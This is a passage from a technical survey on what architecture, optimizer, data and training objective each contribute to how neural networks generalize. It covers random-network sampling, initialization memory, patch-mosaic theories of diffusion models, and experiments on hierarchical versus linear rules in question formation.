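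Common pairs end up with high estimates, so the walk spends as much time on rare networks as on common ones. The longest run took 645 hours. The table shows the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors, next to the average result of gradient descent for the same architecture.

| Training images | Random, MNIST | Gradient descent, MNIST | Random, FashionMNIST | Gradient descent, FashionMNIST |
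|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST the gap shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues take this as a sign that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

Some of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since both methods improve and neither can exceed 100% accuracy. The ratio of test errors is less affected by this, and by that measure gradient descent's advantage grew. The random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 MNIST images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Gradient descent's odds of a correct answer were 3.6 times as high as the random networks' with 30 images, 2.5 times with 300, and 2.6 times with 600, so by this measure its advantage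 shrank and then stayed about the same.

The evidence that random networks catch up is stronger on FashionMNIST. The ratio of errors fell from 1.7 to 1.4, partly because gradient descent made no progress between 300 and 600 images. With a deeper and a wider network, the ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on FashionMNIST. Whether random networks catch up therefore depends a good deal on the dataset and on how one measures the gap.

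The binary weights are another reason for caution. Gradient descent makes small adjustments to weights, which is impossible when a weight can only be +1 or −1, so the researchers used a workaround designed for such networks. The workaround may have made gradient descent less effective, and binary networks may also have a different function prior from ordinary ones. Pakman and colleagues say they were not trying to model modern large-scale training.

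The experiments also did not reach the result they are meant to explain, that a typical network that fits the training data does as well as a trained one. Peleg and Hein's guess-and-check runs used at most 32 training images, while Yang and colleagues used much more data, according to Pakman and colleagues. Even with 600 images, gradient descent did better than the random binary networks in every comparison.

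Width could also explain part of the conflict. Typical networks had a smaller advantage over SGD in Yang and colleagues' wider networks, and only SGD benefited from width in Peleg and Hein's experiments. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) has a consistent theoretical result for matrix factorization, in which a learner fills in a table of numbers from some of its entries by writing the table as a product of several matrices. The paper proves that the volume hypothesis fails there when the width is large compared with the depth, so good results require gradient descent or something like it.

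This fits poorly with the close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random draws in wide networks. But matrix factorization is a much simpler problem than image classification, and in the binary networks, widening a layer helped the random draws too.

Gradient descent doesn't always improve on a random draw. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a conference talk that extends Yang and colleagues' work, compares this to a liquid that cools too quickly and sets as glass. According to the talk, the optimizer can reduce the error so fast that it traps the network among weights that generalize badly.

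### Memory of the starting scale

Another way to test what survives training is to change the starting point and see whether the result changes. Das and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 experiments showed how differently SGD and Adam depend on the starting scale, call the result's dependence on the starting point "initialization memory". To measure it, they average the test accuracy over ten random seeds at each starting scale σ_w and subtract the lowest average from the highest. The table gives some results for their small convolutional network, ResNet-9, with scales from 0.1 to 2.5 and batches of 128 images.

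| Training procedure | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001, 300 passes | 26.5 points |
| The same for 5,000 passes | about 26 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01, strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Standard tuned SGD procedure | 0.0 points |

The standard procedure combines large steps, momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), a mild penalty on large weights, and randomly altered copies of the training images. It reached 94.2% accuracy, the highest in the study. The results of slow SGD still depended on the starting scale after 5,000 passes through the training data.

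Das and colleagues explain the difference with a tiny network that has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. Let the input be 1, the target y and the error r = ab − y. A gradient step of size η on r² subtracts 2ηrb from a and 2ηra from b. After the step, the difference between the squared weights is

a² − b² → (a² − b²)(1 − 4η²r²)

With η = 0.001 and r = 1, a step removes only four millionths of this difference, and it removes even less as r shrinks. The starting imbalance between the weights therefore persists almost unchanged. A penalty on large weights removes the imbalance much faster because it shrinks a² and b² directly. Adam also removes it faster because it rescales the two weights' gradients separately, so the changes to a² and b² no longer cancel.

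For larger networks, Das and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting under SGD by adding up the squared step sizes and dividing by the batch size. For slow SGD with batches of 128, the total is about 0.0007 after 300 passes and only 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and steps ten times as large, the total reaches about 4.7 after 300 passes, and the spread fell from 22.8 points to 9.7. They present these totals as a guide to the experiments, not a theorem about real networks.

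They conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from the regularizing effects of training, not from the map between weights and functions at initialization. The experiment doesn't support that strong a conclusion, because the runs it compared all used the same architecture. Anything the architecture contributed equally at every starting scale would not affect the spread, so a spread of zero is equally consistent with the architecture determining nearly everything or very little.

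The starting scale is also a poor way to vary the function prior in these networks, because they use batch normalization, which cancels the overall size of the weights just before it. In those layers, making the starting weights 25 times larger leaves the random function almost unchanged but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Relative to the size of the weights, an SGD step is then 625 times smaller. Adam corrects for the size of the gradient, so its relative steps shrink only 25-fold. Much of the spread under slow SGD may therefore reflect differences in effective step size rather than in the bias of the starting functions.

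Initialization memory also averages over seeds, so it can't detect the trace that an individual draw of the initial weights leaves after training. SeedPrint found a faint trace of this kind in trained language models. Testing the architecture's own effect would require changing the architecture while keeping the rest of the training procedure fixed.

### The volume around one trained network

Guess-and-check cannot produce a language model, but researchers can estimate its chance of success. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated a one in 10^360,000,000 chance that a random draw from its initialization would land in a region near the trained weights where predictions have an average KL divergence of less than 0.01 from the trained model's.

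Their method starts at the trained weights, moves in a random direction and records the distance at which the predictions change too much. It estimates the region's volume from many such distances. But with 31 million weights, volume grows so fast with distance that making the region 1% longer in every direction multiplies its volume by about 10^134,000. A few long directions can therefore account for most of the volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them.

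Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by using records that Adam keeps during training to sample flatter directions more often. This raised the estimates considerably, but they don't know how close the new estimates are to the true values. The figure for Pythia is almost 12 factors of ten per weight, while a standard 32-bit number has only about seven significant digits. Either the estimate is still much too low, or training has moved many weights far outside their usual starting range.

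Even if it is accurate, a figure this small wouldn't refute the volume hypothesis, which compares good networks with bad ones. The figure also covers only the region around one model, and a random draw could produce a different model that predicts text equally well.

Scherlis and Belrose trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one "poisoned" by an extra term in the objective that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images, and by the end of training the region of parameter space around it had a smaller estimated volume. This fits the idea that functions that generalize well take up more of parameter space. It doesn't show that SGD finds them for that reason, because the altered objective pushed the poisoned network toward the worse function.

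Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples exactly from P_B in real networks. They find it more plausible that an optimizer reaches each low-error region with probability proportional to its total volume but does not sample fairly within the region. Testing this would require measuring the volume of all the starting weights that lead to a given result, which they have not done.

### Early biases and changes of architecture

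A preference can also be strong early in training and disappear later. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on real photographs and tested them during training on altered ones. They edited photographs of one class, such as airplanes, so that the values at each pixel were distributed as in another, such as trucks, but left the correlations between pixels largely intact. Between roughly the 16th and the 4,096th training step, the networks tended to assign these images to the second class, most often around step 512. They later stopped because they had learned to use more complicated features.

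The same researchers gave Pythia language models text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. During training, the models first got better at predicting this text, then worse. Much later they improved again by picking up the statistics from the text in front of them. In both cases the networks learned simple patterns first but no longer relied on them in the same way by the end of training. Belrose and colleagues followed one kind of simplicity and did not compare it with the function prior, so their result shows that simple patterns have a temporary advantage but does not show that every starting preference is lost.

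An experiment with language models comes closer to isolating the architecture. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues replaced the GELU activation function with a curve of adjustable shape and added another such curve to the attention layers. They fitted the curves on one kind of text while training several models together, then froze the curves and trained new models from random weights. Only 128 numbers, 64 for each curve, carried over to the new models. The researchers trained more than 6,000 models, each with 40 to 120 million weights.

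The table shows accuracy on a set of mathematics questions. In the rows marked "frozen", the researchers trained only the embeddings and left everything else random.

| Model | Standard activation | Fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, frozen | 22.3% | 39.5% |
| 4 layers, fully trained | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| 12 layers, frozen | 23.0% | 35.2% |
| 12 layers, fully trained | 88.4% | 89.7% |

In the four-layer model, the fitted curves beat the standard activation by 17.2 points when the model was frozen, but by only 0.8 points after full training. This drop exaggerates how much of the benefit was lost, because accuracy after training was near its ceiling. The fitted curves removed 22% of the errors in the frozen four-layer model and 6% in the fully trained one. With 12 layers, they removed 16% of the errors in the frozen model and 11% in the fully trained one. Training therefore made up for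 most of the standard activation's relative disadvantage in the smaller model, but less than half of it in the larger one.

The curves' usefulness depended on the data they were fitted to, not just on their flexibility. When the researchers fitted them to text with the tokens in scrambled order, the resulting models did very poorly. Curves fitted to mathematics also did worse than the standard activation on ordinary language and code, though curves fitted to language worked reasonably well on mathematics.

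These curves, like supermasks, come from a search on data, though they carry far less information. Their advantage also depended on the training procedure. Step sizes normally shrink toward the end of training, and the standard models often improved sharply then. When the researchers kept the step size constant and averaged the weights from several points in training, the models with fitted curves had a much larger lead.

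## Image generators whose output can be predicted from their architecture

In most of the experiments so far, the architecture made some functions more likely than others but did not determine which one a trained network would compute. But for small convolutional image generators, researchers can calculate a close approximation of the image a particular trained network will produce.

These generators are diffusion models. During training, a diffusion model receives images with added noise. If u is a training image and ε is random noise, the noisy image is

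y = au + σε, with a² + σ² = 1

The number σ sets the noise level, from almost none to pure noise. The denoiser network receives y and σ and is trained to minimize the squared difference between its output and u. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps toward the denoiser's current estimate while σ falls to zero. In the version these studies use, the steps add no further randomness, so the starting noise determines the final picture. Researchers can therefore compare two denoisers by giving both the same noise.

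### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

The squared error is smallest when the denoiser returns an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source of y:

D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y) uᵢ, where wᵢ(y) ∝ exp(−‖y − auᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. When the noise is strong, they are nearly equal, and D(y) is a blurred average of the whole dataset. As the noise falls, the training image closest to y gains weight. The next step moves y toward that image, which increases its weight further, and the process ends at an exact copy of it.

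A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training images. Real models often produce new images, so they must fall short of the objective. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, propose that convolutional networks fall short in a predictable way because their architecture prevents them from computing D(y).

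### The best denoiser under two constraints

Kamb and Ganguli impose two constraints on the denoiser. Locality means the output at a pixel q depends only on a small patch of y around q. Equivariance to shifts means the denoiser applies the same rule at every position. They then solve for the function with the smallest squared error among those that satisfy both constraints.

With locality alone, every pixel is a separate problem. The best output at q is still an average over the training images, but the weights compare only patches. If P_q(y) is the patch of y around q, the solution is

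D_q(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(q), where wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖P_q(y) − aP_q(uᵢ)‖² / 2σ²)

Distant pixels can now move toward different training images, but a patch in the top left corner can still come to resemble only the top left corner of a training image.

Equivariance removes that restriction. A single rule has to serve every position, so it must give the answer with the smallest error over all the places where a noisy patch could have come from. The average then runs over every patch p, from every position in every training image:

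D_q(y) = Σ_p w_p p₀, where w_p ∝ exp(−‖P_q(y) − ap‖² / 2σ²)

Here p₀ is the pixel at the center of p. Kamb and Ganguli write their formulas in terms of the score, (aD(y) − y)/σ², which points in the direction that increases the probability of y fastest. They call the two solutions the local score machine and the equivariant local score machine. A model with equivariance but not locality could produce only shifted copies of its training images.

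Kamb and Ganguli also prove that if the process converges, every pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value at the center of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call such a picture a patch mosaic.

Their simplest example has two training images, one entirely white (+1) and one entirely black (−1), with patches of 3 by 3 pixels and edges that wrap around. Let S be the sum of the nine noisy values around a pixel. The white patch then has exp(2aS/σ²) times the weight of the black one, and the formula reduces to

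D_q(y) = tanh(aS/σ²)

When the noise is almost gone, this is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of S, so each pixel in the finished picture has the majority color of its own patch. Many pictures meet this condition. In an image 32 pixels wide, for example, vertical stripes at least two pixels wide can form about 4.9 million patterns, and all of them meet it. The perfect denoiser follows the same formula, except that S is the sum over the whole image, so the pixels all turn white or all turn black.

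### Comparison with trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formulas on two kinds of convolutional network without attention. One was a small ResNet in which each output pixel can depend only on a patch of at most 17 by 17 input pixels, called its receptive field. The other was a U-Net, an hourglass-shaped network like the one used in the deep image prior, with a receptive field that covers the whole image.

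Both networks pad the image with zeros at its edges, which breaks equivariance there because the zeros in a patch indicate how far it is from the edge. An adjusted formula therefore compares edge patches only with training patches at the same distance from the same edge.

The table shows the median r² over 100 pictures. An r² of 1 means the formula's picture and the network's vary from pixel to pixel in exactly the same pattern. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The columns marked "copying" give the score of the perfect denoiser, which can only reproduce training images.

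| Dataset | ResNet, formula | ResNet, copying | U-Net, formula | U-Net, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

This match is unusually close for a theory of a trained network, and it holds for individual pictures. It depends somewhat on the number of steps used to generate each picture, which was 150 for the networks and 20 for the formula. When the networks also took 20 steps, the scores fell to between 0.90 and 0.94 for the ResNet and between 0.81 and 0.91 for the U-Net, a difference that Kamb and Ganguli could not explain.

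The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula predicted the same errors from the same noise. Late in image generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are forming elsewhere.

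The theory has one adjustable parameter, the width of the patches, which needs a different value at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli found these values by running the trained networks and choosing the widths at which the formula best matched the networks' output. The patches were large at the start and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels by the end. The architecture limits the ResNet's patches to 17 by 17 pixels but doesn't require them to shrink, and Kamb and Ganguli could not predict the widths in advance. Their predictions therefore need a trained network as well as the architecture and the training images.

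Attention makes the formula's predictions less accurate because it lets distant parts of the image influence each other. For a U-Net with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the prediction that the network copies training images. Where the formula predicted a mosaic, the network often seemed to produce a recognizable object against a smoother background.

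### Whether locality comes from the data

Kamb and Ganguli treat locality as a property of convolutional networks. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that networks instead learn it from the training images. They point out that transformers can also generate new images, although their attention layers connect all parts of the picture, and that a typical U-Net's receptive field also covers the whole picture.

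The argument begins with the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser. It splits an image into the principal components of the dataset, which are patterns of pixels that tend to vary together. If a component has variance λ and the noise has variance v, the filter multiplies that component by λ/(λ + v). It therefore leaves a component almost unchanged when λ is much larger than v, and suppresses it when λ is much smaller.

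A two-pixel example shows how this produces locality. Suppose each pixel has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as neighboring pixels in a photograph might. Their principal components are the sum and the difference, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. At a noise variance of 1, the filter keeps 66% of the sum and 9% of the difference. The estimate for one pixel then gives a weight of 0.37 to its own noisy value and 0.28 to its neighbor's. At a noise variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbor's weight would be zero at any noise level. The filter therefore uses a pixel's surroundings only to the extent that they are informative about it, and uses them less as the noise falls. The patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure also shrink as the noise falls.

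Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly an output pixel responds to each input pixel in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar response patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On a collection of centered faces, the patterns were no longer local. An output pixel near one eye, for example, also responded to input pixels around the other eye.

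They then tinted a W-shaped area in every CIFAR-10 image, with a new random color for each image, and trained a U-Net from scratch. At low noise levels, the network's response pattern took the shape of the W. The architecture was the same, so the nonlocal pattern must have come from the data.

Finally, they replaced the square patches in the formula with masks calculated from the Wiener filter, so they no longer needed a trained network to find the patch widths. On CIFAR-10, the new formula's r² was 0.59, compared with 0.41 for the Wiener filter alone and 0.30 for Kamb and Ganguli's formula. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the networks were different and this version of r² can fall below zero. A second network with the same architecture but a different random seed scored 0.85, so the new formula still leaves much unexplained.

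The experiments make a strong case that the data shape the response patterns of networks in which each output pixel can depend on the whole image. They don't show that the data alone explain why the networks produce new pictures. The perfect denoiser uses the same data and only copies training images, so a network must also have some limit or bias that keeps it from becoming the perfect denoiser. The Wiener filter is limited too, because it must be linear.

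Kamb and Ganguli's results from a ResNet and a U-Net trained on the same faces also suggest that architecture affects the output. The ResNet cannot use the edges of an image when computing pixels at its center, and it fitted the equivariant formula better than the purely local one (0.96 to 0.90). The U-Net can use the edges to locate each pixel, and it fitted the purely local formula better (0.90 to 0.85). Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects picture quality, but they consider its main role to be capturing the patterns of locality in the data.

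### Similar pictures from different architectures

*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models with different architectures and training settings generated nearly identical pictures. This suggests that architecture isn't the main influence, since if it were, convolutional networks and transformers should produce clearly different pictures from the same noise.

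Niedoba and colleagues looked for the reason in the denoisers. They compared two convolutional U-Nets and two transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, with the perfect denoiser. All four were close to it when the noise was very weak or very strong, but departed from it in similar ways at intermediate levels.

Niedoba and colleagues suggest that local calculations meet the training objective well at most noise levels. If a training image has only a little noise, a small patch is enough to identify it, so a local denoiser produces the same output as the perfect one. If the noise is very strong, both return roughly the average of the dataset. A network can therefore rely on small patches with little increase in training error. The difference matters during generation, when the network's input is not a noisy version of any training image. The perfect denoiser pulls such an image toward its nearest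 neighbor in the training set, while a local one assembles a new image.

To test this, Niedoba and colleagues built a denoiser that estimates many overlapping patches separately and averages the results. It involves no training, although they chose the patch shapes by measuring a trained network. On a similarity score designed to detect copied images, its pictures averaged 0.55 when compared with those of the trained networks, while the perfect denoiser's averaged 0.34. The patch-based denoiser's pictures had the right general content, but small errors accumulated from step to step and caused visible flaws.

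These results count against any explanation that applies only to convolutional networks. They are consistent with locality coming from the data or from a bias that convolutional networks and transformers share.

### One set of faces, five networks

The networks in those comparisons were all established designs that work well. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, instead made small changes to a U-Net, trained every version on the same 1,000 CelebA faces, and generated pictures from the same starting noise. A network with more pooling layers shrinks the image more times and has a larger receptive field.

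| U-Net version | Generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Edges that wrap around | Pictures that ignore location in the frame |

The data were identical, so their statistics alone can't explain why one network copied and another did not. Locality alone can't explain the results either, because the versions with fewer channels and with wrapped edges had the same receptive field as the standard network but produced very different pictures. Kamb and Ganguli had found a similar effect of wrapped edges on MNIST, where both the trained ResNet and the formula produced textures more often than recognizable digits.

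A network without locality can also produce new pictures. Levine and Weiss trained MLPs, in which every unit can depend on the whole image, on the same 1,000 faces. With 1,000 hidden units, the MLP copied its training images. With 500 or 100, it generated new faces, but with less detail.

An image generator can produce new images that are bad. Levine and Weiss prove that a diffusion model with a linear denoiser always generates samples from a single Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data. If the data form three separate clusters, many of the new samples will wrongly fall in the gaps between them. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only when the inductive bias of its architecture fits the data.

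The evidence about U-Nets consists of sample pictures rather than counts of copies, and adding a pooling layer to a U-Net usually adds weights and enlarges the receptive field. A training set of 1,000 images is small enough for a network to memorize, which probably makes the architecture's influence more visible. The different architectures that produced similar pictures were trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so their similarity does not contradict these results. With more data, a range of good architectures may learn much the same denoiser.

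### What the predictions required

Kamb and Ganguli's calculation was possible largely because the objective is a squared error. The best output is then always an average, and the constraints only change which training patches enter it and with what weights. Their two constraints, locality and equivariance, are simple enough that one can write the result exactly. Nobody has yet found an equally simple description of what attention layers allow, and the predictions were much less accurate for the network that had them.

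The formula also needs the training images. Without them, the two constraints imply only that the pictures will be mosaics, not what the pieces will look like. The formula is slow because it compares each patch with every patch in the dataset. In tests by Lukoianov and colleagues, who had not optimized any of the methods for speed, it took about 78 times as long as the trained network to generate a CIFAR-10 picture.

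The formula does not include the optimizer, the starting weights or the random seed. For these small networks, training seems to come close to the best denoiser that the constraints allow, whichever weights it starts from. The optimizer could still affect the formula's predictions through the patch widths, because Kamb and Ganguli took those from trained networks.

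## Which rule a network learns when the data allow two

For the small image generators, the constraints and the training images together largely determined the final picture. Training data usually determine the result less fully. Several rules can fit every example equally well, and only the network's behavior on a new kind of input shows which one it learned.

The best-studied case is how English speakers form questions. To turn "The walruses do dance" into a question, a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "do" to the front. A child who hears many such questions could conclude that speakers move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or that they move the auxiliary of the main clause. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear very few sentences that distinguish these rules and yet all learn the second, so they must have an inborn bias toward grammatical structure. Other linguists dispute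 how rare those sentences are. Researchers can test neural networks for such a bias directly because they control every training sentence.

### One sentence under two rules

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on artificial English sentences built from a 75-word vocabulary. A marker at the end of each sentence indicated whether the network had to copy it or turn it into a question. In the training examples for questions, a relative clause such as "that don't sing" could follow the object but never the subject, so the main clause's auxiliary was always the first auxiliary in the original sentence.

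| Statement | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The walruses do see the yaks that don't sing. | Do the walruses see the yaks that don't sing? | Do the walruses see the yaks that don't sing? |
| The walruses that don't sing do dance. | Don't the walruses that sing do dance? | Do the walruses that don't sing dance? |

In training, the networks had to turn statements of the first kind into questions, and both rules fit those examples. The networks only had to copy statements of the second kind until the test, when they had to turn those into questions too.

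The networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the question, so the researchers scored only its first word. A network scores 0% if it follows the linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary, and 100% if it follows the hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. Nearly all the networks began their questions with one of these two auxiliaries, so a low score indicates the linear rule rather than some other kind of error.

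### Recurrent networks and trees

McCoy and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector called the hidden state after each word. A second network then produces the output. They compared a simple recurrent unit with two more elaborate ones, the GRU and the LSTM, whose gates control how much information the network keeps from word to word. Some of the networks also had attention, which let the second network use the hidden states for all the input words, selected by either location or content. The table gives the median first-word accuracy over 100 random seeds.

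| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

None of these design choices is obviously related to grammar, yet they moved the median from 1% to 78%. They also interacted, since choosing by content instead of location improved the simple unit's results but made the GRU's much worse.

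Part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM came from the range of values each can store. The GRU keeps its hidden values between −1 and 1, while the LSTM has a memory whose values can grow without limit. Unlimited values make it easier to count words, and a network that counts words can easily track which auxiliary came first. Limiting the LSTM's memory in the same way as the GRU's raised its score with attention by location from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

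Scores also depended on the seed. With attention by content, individual networks with the simple unit scored from 17% to 90%, so the median of 64% is a poor predictor of any one network's score.

The researchers then built networks whose computation follows the sentence's grammatical tree, combining words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. With the correct tree for every sentence, these networks scored 99%. They also produced 69% of the questions without error, while every other design was close to zero. With trees that ignored the grammar and always branched to the right, the score fell to 5%. An ordinary GRU that received the correct trees as brackets in the text reached only 35%. The strong bias therefore required both a tree-shaped computation and the correct tree, a lot of help that the other networks didn't have.

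In a second task, the networks had to change sentences from past to present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims" to agree with "zebra", but a rule based on the nearest noun gives "swim". No sequential network chose the correct form more than 5% of the time, not even those that had preferred the hierarchical rule for questions. The tree networks scored 94%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that only the tree networks had a general hierarchical bias, and that a network may need grammatical structure in its architecture to learn syntax from text as people do.

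Training data could override even this bias toward the hierarchical rule. When the data included questions that only the linear rule could explain, the tree networks learned that rule and started 100% of the questions with the word it requires. Sequential GRUs learned the hierarchical rule just as well from data that required it.

### Transformers and the training procedure

In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) repeated the question task with small transformers. The median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, lower than for any recurrent network they tested, and ten random seeds gave almost identical results. The transformers also followed linear rules when changing tense and negating sentences. Petty and Frank inferred that transformers do well on grammar tests because of their huge training sets rather than any helpful bias in the architecture.

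Petty and Frank stopped training early, as is usual once a network stops improving on familiar kinds of sentences. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained far longer, and their transformers eventually adopted the hierarchical rule. They called this structural grokking. The network moves from one rule to another, rather than from memorized answers to a rule as in ordinary grokking. Networks of intermediate depth did best. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, report first-word accuracy in these experiments of roughly 34% without the extra training and 92% with it. Petty and Frank's result therefore could not be a fixed property of transformers.

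Longer training was not the only change, however. Petty and Frank had trained their networks to produce an output from a given input, while Murty and colleagues had trained theirs as language models, which predict every token of the input as well. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested this difference by comparing five training objectives. In one of their examples, the statement and its marker take up 11 tokens and the question another 10. Language modeling reduces

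−Σᵢ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to 21

A closely related objective sums only from i = 12, which leaves out the errors in predicting the statement. The transformer and the training sentences can be the same for both objectives.

With language modeling, the transformers scored 76% on average over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%. With the shorter sum, the best average among the many depths and widths that Ahuja and colleagues tried was 60%. Three of the five seeds at that setting still reached 100%, so the objective affected how often the transformers learned the hierarchical rule but didn't fully determine whether they did. The other three objectives did worse.

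The same change of objective also affected recurrent networks. A GRU learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as a language model, but not when trained only to produce the output. So what looked in 2020 like a bias of the recurrent architecture depended partly on the objective.

A likely reason is that copying or rearranging a statement takes little grammar, because all the words are already there. A language model also has to predict the statement itself. After "the walruses that see the yak", it has to predict "do" rather than "does", which requires connecting the verb with a subject several words earlier. Ahuja and colleagues offer a related explanation based on simplicity. They compared grammars for an easier task, in which the network only had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. A hierarchical grammar combined a short description with a close fit to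 whole sentences better than a linear one did. On another dataset, the linear grammar did better on this measure, and the transformers did not generalize hierarchically.

A network can contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30% on unfamiliar questions, and searched for attention heads to switch off. Switching off one set of heads raised the score to 100%. Switching off another lowered it to 0%, though the network still answered all the familiar questions correctly. These masks choose among only 48 heads, so each can store at most 48 bits, whereas supermasks choose among millions of weights. The same search failed on random networks, which is good evidence that training had created both rules.

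### Other sentences in the training data

All these studies used a dataset in which half the examples were statements to copy. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis changed the statements but not the questions, and trained language models from 50 random seeds on each version.

Which rule the networks learned depended on whether the statements contained center embedding, a clause in the middle of another clause, as in "The walruses that don't sing do dance". The networks strongly favored the hierarchical rule when all the statements had center embedding, but none of the 50 seeds produced a network with that rule when no statements did. Every network in both groups scored 100% on familiar questions. The earlier results for language models therefore relied on sentences that seemed unrelated to forming questions.

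McCoy and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2020. A GRU trained only on the tense task chose the correct verb form 4% of the time. When they also trained it on questions and used the same auxiliaries in both tasks, the figure rose to 99%. They suspected that the GRU had learned verb agreement from the statements in the question dataset, rather than acquiring a general preference for hierarchical rules.

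When the training data mixed the two kinds of statements, the outcome depended on the random seed. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, some networks settled on one rule and ended at either 0% or 100%. Others kept switching between the rules during training, although their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used 80 seeds for each combination of model size and data mix and also found that scores fell into two clusters. When scores cluster this way, the average may be 50% even though almost no network scores near 50%.

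The variety of the data mattered separately from its complexity. When the center-embedded statements had fewer than five grammatical structures, the networks applied the hierarchical rule to those structures but could not extend it to others. With five to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably adopted the rule.

The same kind of ambiguity arises when a network learns to recognize correct strings of brackets, because it can check either that a string has equally many opening and closing brackets or that the brackets are properly nested. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), transformers could settle on the counting rule as soon as they mastered the training task, but generally took longer to learn nesting. Only three transformers followed the nesting rule completely. Deeper networks also varied more on unfamiliar strings,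 which made their behavior harder to predict.

A network that has learned a hierarchical rule may not have learned a general preference for such rules. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models first on one language and then on English. They removed sentences that would reveal the hierarchical rule for verb agreement from the English text, but in some runs kept such sentences in the first language. They then measured how often the model preferred the correct English verb (chance is 50%).

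| First language | Without revealing sentences | With revealing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The revealing sentences helped by less than two points when they came from another language. Even with English in both stages, the benefit disappeared when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the words different token numbers in the second stage. Much of what the models had learned about agreement was evidently tied to particular tokens.

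### A transformer with a stack

The data and the objective matter a great deal, but architecture also affects which rule a network learns when both stay fixed. DuSell and Cotterell replaced one of a transformer's five attention layers with a layer that simulates a stack, a list that allows items to be added or removed only at the top. A stack suits nested sentences because a network can store "the walruses", process the relative clause and then return to the stored subject. In the most successful version, the layer tracks many possible sequences of additions and removals at once, so it isn't limited to one reading of the sentence.

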